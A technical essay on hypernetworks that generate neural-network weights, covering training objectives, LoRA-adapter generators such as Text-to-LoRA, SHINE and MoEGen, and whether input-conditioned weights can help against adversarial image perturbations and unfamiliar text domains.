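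The trouble is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Han and colleagues list several reasons, the most important being that hidden units have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. A layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ equivalent orderings. Similarly, in a layer followed by batch normalisation, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant doesn't change the output.

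Regression can fail when different weights compute the same function. For example, a network can compute |x| with two hidden units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One trained copy might have incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Another might have incoming weights (−1, 1) and the same outgoing weights, and both would compute |x| exactly. If a generator receives the same c for both copies and is trained to minimize the squared distance to their weights, its best prediction is their average. The average has incoming weights (0, 0), so the resulting network outputs zero for every x.

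Separately trained models can have similar hidden units in different orders, which makes their weights harder to predict. Researchers usually get around this by starting the target models from the same weights, so that their units mostly keep the same roles, and predicting the change from that start. They can also reorder the units of separately trained models until they match. Wang and Hebert avoided most of the problem by predicting only the last layer of a classifier on top of fixed features, because that layer has no hidden units to reorder.

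LoRA adapters have a version of the same problem, because different matrices A and B can give the same update. The update is the product BA, which doesn't change if every number in B is doubled and every number in A is halved. More generally, multiplying B on the right by any invertible r × r matrix and A on the left by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. A generator trained to copy A and B separately would be learning one arbitrary choice among infinitely many, so the distance should be measured on the product instead.

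### Training through the generated weights

The other objective ignores what good weights look like and asks only that the main network do well with them. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* states it compactly. In the notation used here, it is

min over Φ of E[ L(f(x; θ + h(c; Φ)), y) ]

The main network runs with the generated weights, and the loss compares its output with the correct answer. The gradient of the loss shows how each generated weight should change, and the chain rule converts this into a change to Φ, the generator's own weights. Training needs no target weights θ*, and equivalent sets of weights get the same loss.

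In a simple example, the main network has one weight, w, and computes y = w·x. The generator also has one weight, φ, and computes w = φ·c from its input c. Let x = 2, c = 0.5 and φ = 1, with a correct output of 2. The generated weight is 0.5 and the output is 1, so the loss ½(1 − 2)² is 0.5. The gradient with respect to w is (1 − 2) × 2 = −2, so the gradient with respect to φ is −2 × 0.5 = −1. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 raises φ to 1.1. The generated weight becomes 0.55 and the output becomes 1.1, which is closer to 2.

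Almost all recent generators are trained this way, although it takes a lot of computation. Augenstein and colleagues point out that their training requires sending gradients through two language models, the one being adapted and the one inside the generator. After training, though, producing an adapter takes only a forward pass.

Language-model researchers often train the generator to match a teacher rather than the correct answer. The teacher is the main model with some text in its prompt, and the student is the same model with the text removed and the generated adapter attached. Training pushes the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Augenstein and colleagues found this highly beneficial for their personalised adapters. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the generator frozen and trained a small network to combine the signals from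 which it makes adapters. Copying a teacher's probabilities gave better answers than training on the correct answers alone, scoring 29.8 against 24.7 with five documents combined.

When c = x, training requires a label for each input, but the finished generator doesn't. Training adjusts the generator to produce weights that lower the loss on the training inputs. If those inputs are all unaltered, the objective doesn't train the generator to correct altered ones. Training it to do that requires including altered inputs.

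### When larger inputs produce larger weights

Training a weight generator is often unstable. Chauhan and colleagues note that the usual rules for choosing a network's starting weights do not guarantee sensible ones in the main network, because the generator's last layer produces those. They advise using an ordinary network if it can do the job.

Gonzalez Ortiz, Guttag and Dalca (2024), in *Magnitude Invariant Parametrizations Improve Hypernetwork Learning*, traced part of the instability to the generated weights growing in proportion to the generator's input. A typical generator is a stack of layers that multiply by a weight matrix, add a bias and apply a function such as ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Training normally starts with all the biases at zero. Doubling the input to a layer then doubles its output, because ReLU(2u) = 2·ReLU(u),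 and the same holds for every layer after it. The generated weights therefore grow in proportion to the input, and their variance grows with the square of the input. If the conditioning signal ranges from 0.1 to 1, the weights generated at 1 are ten times as large as those generated at 0.1, before the generator has learned anything.

The one-weight example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the next training example has c = 5 instead of 0.5, with φ = 1 and the same x and correct answer. The generated weight is 5, the output is 10, and the gradient with respect to φ is (10 − 2) × 2 × 5 = 80. With the same step size of 0.1, the update moves φ from 1 to −7, which makes the generated weights for both examples much worse.

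Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues showed that the proportionality persists after training. Batch normalisation did not remove it. Other kinds of normalisation did, but by making the generated weights independent of the input, so the generator served no purpose. That result is for single-number inputs. If the input had many numbers, rescaling it to a standard size would still leave its direction for the generator to use.

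One remedy for a weight generator's sensitivity to the size of its input has two parts. The first rescales each input value γ to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces it with the pair (cos(πγ/2), sin(πγ/2)). An input of 0.1 becomes (0.988, 0.156) and an input of 1 becomes (0, 1), so the two inputs remain distinct even though every pair has length 1. The second part adds the generator's output h(c) to a set of ordinary learned weights θ₀, using the general formula for a weight update, θ = θ₀ + h(c). The main network then starts from sensible weights whatever the generator produces.

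They tested this on image classifiers, on medical image segmentation, and on a network that aligns brain scans. Using gradient descent with momentum, the standard generator for the brain scans failed to train at any learning rate they tried, while the revised one trained at many. Using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step sizes automatically, both versions trained, but the revised one trained much faster. Each half of the remedy helped on its own, and the two together worked best. All their generators were fully connected networks trained from scratch, with at most 32 input numbers in the tests of input size. A generator that works from a photograph has thousands of input numbers, but the same argument applies to the photograph's overall scale, since without some correction a brighter photograph would get larger weights simply because it is brighter.

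### From a task description or a document to an adapter

Weight generators are now mainly used for language models, where nearly all of them produce LoRA adapters. Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues introduced one such generator, Text-to-LoRA, in 2025. *PRISP* (2026) describes how it takes a plain-language description of a task and returns the matrices A and B for every layer it adapts, with no further training. A single small network generates the adapter piece by piece, using an extra input that identifies the layer and the kind of matrix.

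Charakorn and colleagues followed it in 2026 with Doc-to-LoRA, which does the same for a document. According to Yang and colleagues, a frozen language model processes the document, a second network compresses its activations into a small set of numbers called the latent, and a last stage turns the latent into an adapter. The system processes a long document in chunks, and the adapter's rank grows with the number of chunks. Training approximates the teacher method, so that the model with the adapter answers as it would with the document in its prompt. SHINE, also from 2026, has the same purpose but takes information from every layer of the frozen model, and the parts of its generator that serve different layers exchange information before they produce the adapter.

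Instead of using any of these generators, one can put the text in the prompt. *LatentSkill* (2026) compares the two approaches on ALFWorld, a text game where an agent does household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the text was a "skill" explaining how to approach the task. All the generators learned from the same 737 example runs by OpenAI's o3, of which 237 were from ALFWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in rooms like those in training and in new ones.

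| Method | Skill text in the prompt | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | No | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Skill in the prompt | Yes | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| All weights fine-tuned | Yes | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| A separate ordinary adapter for each skill | No | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Text-to-LoRA | No | 50.7 | 47.8 |
| SHINE | No | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| LatentSkill | No | 74.3 | 69.4 |

Text-to-LoRA did worse than putting the skill in the prompt, and in new rooms it was hardly better than using no skill. SHINE and LatentSkill did better than the prompt. LatentSkill uses SHINE's architecture, so most of its lead over SHINE probably comes from its extra training on about 171,000 skill documents collected from GitHub.

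The comparison with prompting favors the generators, because they were trained on o3's runs and the prompted model was not. A fairer baseline is Qwen3-8B with all its weights fine-tuned on the same runs and the skill still in the prompt. LatentSkill beat this baseline by about 20 points, though ordinary fine-tuning may have overfitted to so few runs. The runs covered only five ALFWorld skills, so the result gives little evidence about how the generator handles a skill unlike those it trained on. On question-answering tasks with a search tool, LatentSkill beat the prompted skill by only 3.0 points.

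Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) run the generator more often in *vSFT*. After an agent fails a task, a second model writes feedback on what went wrong, and the generator turns the instructions and the recent feedback into a new adapter for the next attempt. They trained the generator to make the agent reproduce successful runs that had originally relied on text in the prompt. With a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model, they report success rates 13.9% higher on ALFWorld and 18.2% higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop, than Reflexion, which keeps the feedback in the prompt. This generator, too, was trained on successful runs, which Reflexion doesn't need.

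These methods are useful because they avoid putting the same text in the prompt repeatedly. Augenstein and colleagues recommend generated adapters for a phone user's lasting habits, such as writing style. They don't claim that these adapters help with the needs of a single query, which they suggest handling in the prompt.

### An adapter for each prompt

MoEGen generates its adapter from the same prompt x that the main model answers. A document adapter can add information that the prompt lacks, but the main model already receives all of x, so an adapter generated from x can only change how the model processes it. A fair comparison is therefore with a good static adapter.

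MoEGen's router selects two codes for each adapted matrix, each a vector of 32 numbers. To generate a row of A, the hypernetwork joins each code to a learned 32-number vector for that row, and a single linear layer turns the resulting 64 numbers into the row's 64 entries. This layer therefore needs only about 4,000 weights, but Zeng and colleagues also have to store the row vectors and all of B for each matrix. Training minimises the usual next-word prediction loss plus a penalty that stops the router from always choosing the same codes. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with its original behaviour.

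On commonsense questions, MoEGen beat the best static method by 0.8 to 2.4 points across three main models. Its advantage was much larger when one model had to learn four unrelated tasks at once: answering two kinds of medical question, summarizing patients' questions and summarizing US bills. LLaMA-3-8B averaged 61.5% on these tasks with MoEGen and 55.3% with the best alternative, which also chooses among several adapters for each input. Most of the difference came from the bills, where MoEGen scored 43.7 for overlap with a reference summary and the alternative scored 30.3. When Zeng and colleagues removed the router and kept a single hypernetwork that still worked from the prompt, the average fell only to 59.8%.

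It makes sense that per-prompt weights help most when the prompts are very different, since a single adapter then has to be a compromise. When Zeng and colleagues plotted the router's internal values for prompts from eight commonsense benchmarks, the prompts tended to group by benchmark, and the three science benchmarks lay close together. Like the averaged adapters of Khan and colleagues, this grouping suggests that much of the information these generators use from a prompt is what kind of prompt it is.

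### How different are the adapters?

Yang and colleagues measured how much generated adapters differ from one another. They made one adapter with Doc-to-LoRA and another with SHINE for each of 500 passages from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages with questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned ordinary adapters on the same passages, one set by next-word prediction and another on questions and answers. They then treated each adapter as a long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 if two adapters point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

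| Adapters | Main model | Average similarity | Share along one direction | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma2-2B | 0.144 | 15.5% | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuned, next word | Gemma2-2B | 0.005 | 0.6% | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuned, questions | Gemma2-2B | 0.014 | 1.5% | 3.5 |
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 88.8% | 209.4 |
| Fine-tuned, next word | Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.2% | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuned, questions | Qwen3-8B | 0.025 | 2.6% | 6.1 |

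Fine-tuned adapters for different passages have almost nothing in common, while SHINE's are nearly copies of one another and Doc-to-LoRA's are in between. Yang and colleagues also report that generated adapters are more concentrated, meaning that a few directions account for most of their total size. For the strongest direction, this largely follows from their similarity. If 500 adapters of equal size all had a similarity of 0.888 to one another, the strongest direction would account for (1 + 499 × 0.888) / 500, or 88.8%, which matches the figure for SHINE. Yang and colleagues did not subtract the average adapter before measuring, so any part that all the adapters share counts as concentration.

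A shared part is to be expected, because the same generator produces every adapter, and every adapter has to make the main model behave in the same general way, such as answering from memory when there is no document in the prompt. The final layer may also add a constant term, P₀ in the formula above, to every adapter. Adapters fine-tuned on one passage at a time have no such common source.

Judging by the sizes in the table, SHINE's adapters differ considerably from one passage to another, despite their high similarity. If two adapters of equal size have a similarity of 0.888, they share about 89% of their squared size. The other 11% is specific to each passage, so the passage-specific part is about √0.112 = 0.33 times as long as the whole adapter. For SHINE that is a length of about 70, eight times the size of an entire fine-tuned adapter. The similarity is still high because the shared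 part is much larger. Size is a crude guide, though, because a large change in some directions may have little effect on what the model writes.

The question-answering scores are better evidence of whether the adapters are interchangeable. With the adapter made for the right passage, the model scored 66.8 with Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 with SHINE, where 100 means that every answer has exactly the same words as the reference. The best method for combining the adapters of two passages reduced these scores to 50.7 and 50.2, respectively, and with ten passages they fell to 21.0 and 30.2. Combining adapters would have lowered the scores much less if the adapters had been almost interchangeable, so the small differences between SHINE's adapters evidently hold facts about each passage that the model needs.

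Adding SHINE's adapters together without rescaling failed, with a score of 0.0 for five passages. This is expected, because the part the adapters share adds up in full while their individual parts partly cancel. Five adapters with a similarity of 0.888 have a sum about 4.8 times as long as one of them, compared with 2.2 times for five unrelated ones.

Generators can therefore make fine distinctions when the training loss rewards them. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE had to store the particular details of each document to do well in training, and their adapters do store them. MoEGen's loss rewards anything that helps predict the next word, and much of that help seems to come from the type of task. Neither kind of training requires a generator to distinguish an ordinary input from a copy with a few words or pixels changed, and these differ far less than two Wikipedia passages do.

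A generator that responds mostly to the kind of input would produce nearly the same weights for an input x and a slightly altered version of it. An attacker would then gain little by targeting the generator, but the main network would be about as vulnerable as with a static adapter. To correct for the alteration, the generator has to change the weights noticeably when x changes slightly, which also lets an attacker change the weights noticeably through small changes to x.

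## Why might changing the weights undo a change in the input?

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so a change in the weights can cancel a change in the inputs. For a single linear layer, the cancellation is exact. This is the theoretical argument for defending a network by predicting its weights from its input.

### An exact repair for one layer

Suppose a layer with weight matrix W should receive x but instead receives z = x + δ. Its output is Wz = Wx + Wδ, which is wrong by Wδ. Restoring the correct output takes a weight update ΔW for which (W + ΔW)z = Wx, or more simply ΔW·z = −Wδ. One solution is

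ΔW = −Wδzᵀ / (zᵀz)

where zᵀz is the sum of the squares of z's entries. Multiplying this ΔW by z gives −Wδ, as required, for any z that isn't all zeros.

For example, let W = (1, 2), x = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 0.5). The correct output is 1, but the layer receives z = (1, 0.5) and outputs 2. Since Wδ = 1 and zᵀz = 1.25, ΔW = −(1, 0.5) / 1.25 = (−0.8, −0.4). The new weights are (0.2, 1.6), and the output is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

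Other updates also work, such as (−1, 0), because a single equation doesn't determine two weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues use the same formula in *Learning without training* (2025) to show that a weight change can replace part of a language model's prompt. They prove that the formula gives the smallest update with this effect, and that the update doesn't change the layer's response to inputs perpendicular to z. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) gives the reverse update, which makes a layer respond to the original input as it would to the altered one.

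Multiplying the weights by a mask can also undo the change in the input. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* that adding ε to a neuron's inputs x has the same effect as multiplying its weights by 1 + ε/x, entry by entry. Multiplying the weights by x/z, where z = x + ε, reverses this. In the example, the mask is (1, 0), which makes the weights (1, 0) and the output 1. The method fails wherever the attacker has set a nonzero input to exactly zero.

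If the repaired layer is the network's first and all later layers depend only on its output, the whole network gives the same output as it would for x. The update is also a rank-1 LoRA adapter. However, most real networks reuse their weights within a single input. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights and produces about 1,024 outputs for a CIFAR-10 picture, so an exact repair would have to satisfy about 1,024 equations with 27 unknowns. Language models also add a layer's input to its output, which carries δ past the layer's weights, so Dherin and colleagues need a separate vector correction.

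### The repair depends on δ

The larger problem is that the formula contains δ, but the generator receives only z. The table gives three original inputs that could have led to z = (1, 0.5), including the case where no attacker changed the input.

| Original x | Alteration δ | Correct output | Update that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | (−0.8, −0.4) |
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) |
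| (1, 1) | (0, −0.5) | 3 | (0.8, 0.4) |

The generator produces one update for z, so it can restore the output for only one of these originals. Dherin and colleagues can compute the equivalent of δ because they run the model both with and without the text, which a defender can't do.

A classifier doesn't need the exact output, though. If it predicts one class for outputs above zero and another for outputs below, all three originals belong to the same class and z needs no repair. If the dividing line is 1.5, the first original belongs to a different class from the other two, and the generator has to work out which side the original was on, which is the same as working out its label. A generator that always found a good update would therefore already have solved the classification problem.

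### When the altered input still determines the label

Suppose all cats are at 0 on a line, all dogs are at 1, and an attacker can move any point by up to 0.3. An altered cat is then at 0.3 or below and an altered dog is at 0.7 or above, so choosing the nearer of 0 and 1 always gives the right label. If the attacker can move points by up to 0.6, a cat and a dog can both end up at 0.5, and no method can distinguish them.

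In general, an altered input still determines the label if examples of different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives the lowest possible error for two classes when some examples are closer. If an attacker can turn one example from each class into the same input, any classifier gets at most one of them right. Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs, and at most 20 cats can each be paired in this way with a different dog. Every classifier then makes at least 20 errors on the 200 animals, and the paper proves that some classifier makes exactly 20. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the calculation to many classes, where an attacker may be able to turn three or more examples into the same input.

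These limits apply to classifiers with generated weights too, since they also have to give one answer for each altered input.

### Are real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. The last column of the table divides the smallest such distance between training images by twice the attack limit, so a value above 1 means the classes are far enough apart.

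| Dataset | Attack limit | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All four datasets pass. The limit for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but the last figure would still be 5.7 at the more common limit of 4/255. The SVHN and ImageNet distances leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images (three of 73,257 for SVHN). *OCCAM* (2024) later found that classes in Tiny ImageNet were typically separated under several measures of distance, but only in the weaker sense that the distances were not zero.

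Yang and Rashtchian's team also prove that separation is enough for a perfect defence. Their classifier picks the class nearest to the input, which gives the right answer for any alteration of up to half the distance between classes. But finding the nearest class this way depends on knowing every possible image of each class, and in practice we have only the training images.

ℓ∞ separation is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if a single one of their 3,072 colour values differs by 54 steps out of 255, so two pictures of cats can easily be that far apart as well. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point, that an image far from every other class may also be far from the other images of its own class. The measurements therefore don't imply that the nearest training image has the right label.

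They also don't show whether the label still fits the altered picture, since an altered horse can be far from every deer in the dataset and still no longer look like a horse. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a strongly defended model at the 8/255 limit. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, and that human accuracy would therefore level off near 90%.

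### A robust classifier can exist and be impossible to learn

Yang and Rashtchian's team also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Under attack, one network classified about 93% of its training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images, so much of the robustness it learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves that this kind of failure is sometimes unavoidable. Each example in its construction has many large features, each equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the tiny feature can be perfectly accurate, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier must use the large features, and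 because the rule is arbitrary, it can learn each combination's label only by seeing that combination in training.

With 50,000 training examples, the construction has 22 large features, which can be combined in about 4.2 million ways. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations. On the rest, the classifier can only guess once the attacker erases the tiny feature. Prach and Lampert prove that every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy on such problems, even though each problem has a perfect robust classifier. The theorem also covers algorithms that train a weight generator, since no change of weights can restore the erased feature. Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

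### Matching the loss of a whole dataset

A theorem by Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, seems to promise more than the one-layer repair, because it covers any network. They study whether a model's average predictions for two groups of people stay similar when the data change. The theorem concerns a network with weights θ and a dataset whose inputs and labels someone has altered. It asserts that some weight change Δθ gives the same average loss on the original data as the unchanged weights give on the altered data:

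average loss of f(x + δ; θ) on the altered data = average loss of f(x; θ + Δθ) on the original data

The proof assumes a small shift and approximates both losses by straight lines. Altering the data changes the average loss by some number b. Changing the weights changes it by g · Δθ, where g is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The theorem then requires only a solution to g · Δθ = b, one equation with as many unknowns as the network has weights. A solution exists whenever g is not all zeros. For example, if g = (0.3, 0.4) and b = 0.1, then Δθ = (0.12, 0.16) works, since 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.1.

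Jiang and colleagues remark that models that "are not well-trained" easily meet this condition. A well-trained model may not, because training stops making progress when the average gradient is close to zero. The conclusion can still hold, since moving the weights away from a minimum raises the loss, but this only means that changing the weights can make a model as bad as the altered data does. A defence has to lower the loss on altered data. The same straight-line argument would give an update for that, but it would use the gradient on the altered data, which takes labels to compute.

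Individual predictions can also differ even when the average loss matches. Suppose altering the data raises the loss on one review from 0 to 1 and leaves another at 0. A weight change that gives each review a loss of 0.5 produces the same average, so it satisfies the theorem. An input-conditioned generator needs the right answer for each review and has no average loss to work from.

Jiang and colleagues use the theorem to justify training a static model against the worst small changes to its weights. Trinh and colleagues similarly use an upper bound for the loss on corrupted data to justify training with random multipliers on the weights. In both methods the weights vary only during training.

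### A bound on error in a new domain

The standard theory of distribution shift is older. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by somebody new. For every classifier F in a chosen set of classifiers, they prove that

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½d + λ

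plus a term that shrinks as the sample of unlabelled email grows. The divergence d measures how different the two domains look to classifiers in the set. For any two classifiers, compare how often they disagree in the old domain and in the new one. The largest such difference, over all pairs in the set, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, adding both domains together, that any single classifier in the set achieves.

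Let F* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the new domain, F's error rate is at most F*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the old domain, where they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With an old-domain error of 5%, a ½d of 8% and a λ of 4%, the error in the new domain is at most 17%.

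The bound also holds for a model that changes its weights for each input, as long as the set includes the functions such a model can compute. A larger set can reduce λ. For the two-feature review classifier, λ is 0.5 with fixed linear rules, because no single rule suits both novels and cars. With generated weights, λ is 0. But a larger set also contains more pairs of classifiers that may disagree, so d stays the same or grows. The bound doesn't determine which effect is larger, and a smaller bound would not guarantee a smaller error.

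Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If the classifier succeeds, the divergence is large. A generator that chooses weights by domain must also recognise the domain, so it works best when the divergence is large and the bound is therefore loosest.

The theory assumes one fixed new domain, so it fits adversarial examples poorly. An attacker chooses the inputs after studying the model, so each model has its own new domain, and changing the weights changes that domain too.

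### The whole system is one function of the input

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) distinguishes static defences from ones that change a model's inputs or parameters during use, including by conditioning directly on the input. This distinction helps describe how a defence works, but unless the generator uses randomness or remembers earlier inputs, the complete system is still one fixed function, F(x) = f(x; θ + h(x)). As with an ordinary network, an attacker has to find a δ for which F(x + δ) is wrong. The generator helps if it makes F change less when x changes in ways that shouldn't affect the answer.

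Changing the weights can amplify a change in the input just as easily as undo it. Suppose a one-weight network computes w·x with w = 2, and an attacker raises x from 1 to 1.1. With the weight fixed, the output rises from 2 to 2.2. If a generator instead produces w(x) = 2/x, the output stays at 2, because the fall in the weight cancels the rise in the input. If it produces w(x) = 2x, the output rises to 2.42, about twice as large an increase as with the fixed weight. The first generator is useless, though, because it gives the same output for every x. A good generator would cancel the changes an attacker makes and preserve the differences between classes. The formula for F doesn't make such a generator more likely, so training has to produce it.

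### When generated weights need fewer parameters

Weight generation does change how large a network has to be to represent a given function, which can affect how easily training finds that function. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (Galanti and Wolf, 2020) compares two ways of using a conditioning signal I, which is separate from the main input x. The first passes I through a network and feeds the result to the main network alongside x, while the second uses I to generate the main network's weights.

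Giving the network I as extra inputs is a restricted form of generating its weights from I. The first layer multiplies the extra inputs by their weights and adds the result to each unit. This added number depends on I but not on x, so the method amounts to generating only the first layer's biases.

Suppose x has m₁ numbers and I has m₂, and the network has to approximate any smooth function of both to within an error η. For functions with bounded slopes, Galanti and Wolf prove that a main network with generated weights needs about η^(−m₁) parameters. With extra inputs of a fixed size instead of generated weights, it needs at least about η^(−(m₁+m₂)). If x and I have two numbers each and η is 0.1, that is roughly 100 parameters compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

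The comparison doesn't count the generator's parameters, and the theorem allows the generator to be as large as necessary. In general, the generator needs about 10,000 parameters. The total falls to roughly 200 only if the ideal weights are weighted sums of a few fixed patterns, with coefficients that depend smoothly on I. Generators with a linear last layer produce weights of exactly this form.

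Galanti and Wolf also tested both methods on artificial functions and on predicting an image's rotation angle from the original and the rotated copy. Generated weights did better, and improved as the generator got deeper. The main artificial test favoured them because the correct answer was a product of x with a function of I, which is what a generated linear layer computes. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) proves that ordinary ReLU networks with the signal as an extra input can only approximate such products. Its generator made training 79.2% slower than in a similar method without one.

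Galanti and Wolf point out that their theorems don't guarantee that training will find the compact solution. The theorems also don't consider altered inputs, and they are much less informative when the conditioning signal I is x itself. In their setting, the weights generated from one I have to work for many different x. An input-conditioned generator produces weights for a single x, so it could compute the answer itself and pass it to the main network as a bias. The main network could then ignore its input and be tiny, but only because the generator had already computed the answer. The theorems are more relevant to a generator that extracts a small summary of the input, such as the kind of product a review describes, and produces weights that suit every input with the same summary.

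## Do weights generated per example help on unfamiliar domains?

A classifier trained on reviews of books and music could condense a film review into a few words and generate weights from those words. Volk, Ben-David and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Example-based Hypernetworks for Multi-source Adaptation to Unseen Domains*, using domains that had contributed no training data, labelled or unlabelled. The inputs were ordinary text, not text altered by an attacker.

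To handle unfamiliar domains, some researchers had trained one model to ignore whatever differs between domains, while others had trained a separate "expert" for each domain and averaged the experts' predictions. PADA, which Eyal Ben-David and colleagues published in 2022, falls between these approaches. For each input, it generates a short prompt from words typical of the training domains, attaches the prompt to the input and classifies the result with fixed weights. Volk and colleagues conditioned a hypernetwork on PADA's prompt.

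### Words as the conditioning signal

The prompt, which they call a signature, is the name of a domain followed by a few words. To make signatures for training, they first listed words that help identify texts from each domain. A word qualified for a domain's list only if its count in all the other domains together was at most 1.5 times its count in that domain. The list for travel guides included "century" and "island", and the list for transcribed phone calls included "yeah" and "well". For each training text, they chose the five words from its domain's list that were closest in meaning to some word in the text, according to the word vectors of the language model BERT. They then trained T5, Google's text-to-text language model, to write the signature when given the text.

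For a text from a new domain, T5 can mix words from different lists. Given two sentences from a government document about where some homes must put their mailboxes, it wrote "travel: city, area, town, reports, modern". The word "reports" comes from the list for the magazine *Slate*.

BERT turns the signature into a vector of 768 numbers, and a hypernetwork with about three million weights turns that vector into a linear classifier. With two classes, the classifier has 1,538 parameters (2 × 768 weights and 2 biases). A second copy of T5 encodes the text, and the generated classifier scores the encoding. Because the hypernetwork produces only this last layer, it avoids both the size problem and the problem of reordered hidden units.

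### Three versions

The simplest version, Hyper-DN, gives the hypernetwork the name of the domain. The token "UNK", for "unknown", replaces the name for some training examples and every test example. Hyper-DRF gives the hypernetwork the signature instead. Hyper-PADA does the same and also attaches the signature to the text that T5 encodes.

The tests covered 29 settings, each with one domain held out of training. Twenty-four used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and music in four languages. In half of these, the held-out reviews differed from the training reviews in both language and product. For example, a model trained on French, German and Japanese reviews of DVDs and music had to judge English reviews of books. In the other half, only the product was new. The last five settings used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it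 or does neither. Here the held-out domain was a genre, such as fiction or phone calls. The training sets were small, with 3,000 reviews or 10,000 sentence pairs. The inference score in the table is F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three answers.

| Model | Input to the hypernetwork at test time | Sentiment, new language and product (accuracy) | Language inference (F1) |
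|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without adaptation | No hypernetwork | 75.0 | 65.6 |
| Best mixture of experts | No hypernetwork | 81.8 | 63.3 |
| PADA | No hypernetwork | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Hyper-DN | "UNK" for every example | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| Hyper-DRF | Signature | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| Hyper-PADA | Signature, also attached to the text | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Trained on the held-out domain as well | Not applicable | 86.3 | 81.8 |

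Hyper-PADA beat every model without a hypernetwork in 24 of the 29 settings. In the 12 settings where only the product was new, it beat unadapted T5 by 8.4 points on average.

### Most of the gain came from a static model

Hyper-DN's hypernetwork receives the same token for every test example, so it always produces the same classifier. Saving that classifier and deleting the hypernetwork would leave a T5 encoder with a fixed linear classifier, the same design as unadapted T5. Yet Hyper-DN beats unadapted T5 by 8.7 points on sentiment and 11.8 on language inference, compared with 9.5 and 14.8 for Hyper-PADA.

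Hyper-DRF produces different weights for each example, which changed the averages by +0.2 on sentiment and −0.1 on language inference. It beat Hyper-DN in seven of the twelve cross-language settings and two of the five inference settings, about what chance would give. Attaching the signature to the text gave a clearer gain, adding 0.6 points on sentiment and 3.1 on language inference.

Per-example weights may help more once the signature is in the text. Attaching the signature to the text while always giving the hypernetwork "UNK" would test this, but Volk and colleagues did not run that experiment. The nearest comparison is with PADA, which also attaches the signature but learns its classifier directly. PADA uses a single T5 to write signatures and to classify, and a version of Hyper-PADA that does the same scored 79.7 on language inference, 2.7 points above PADA. Some or all of that lead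 could have the same source as Hyper-DN's lead, which does not come from per-example weights.

If the hypernetwork produces a static model, it may help partly because unadapted T5 was poorly trained. On new examples from the training domains, T5 scored 78.7 on cross-language sentiment and Hyper-DN scored 86.7. This 8.0-point gap is nearly as large as the 8.7-point gap on unfamiliar domains, so most of the difference between the two models has little to do with unfamiliarity.

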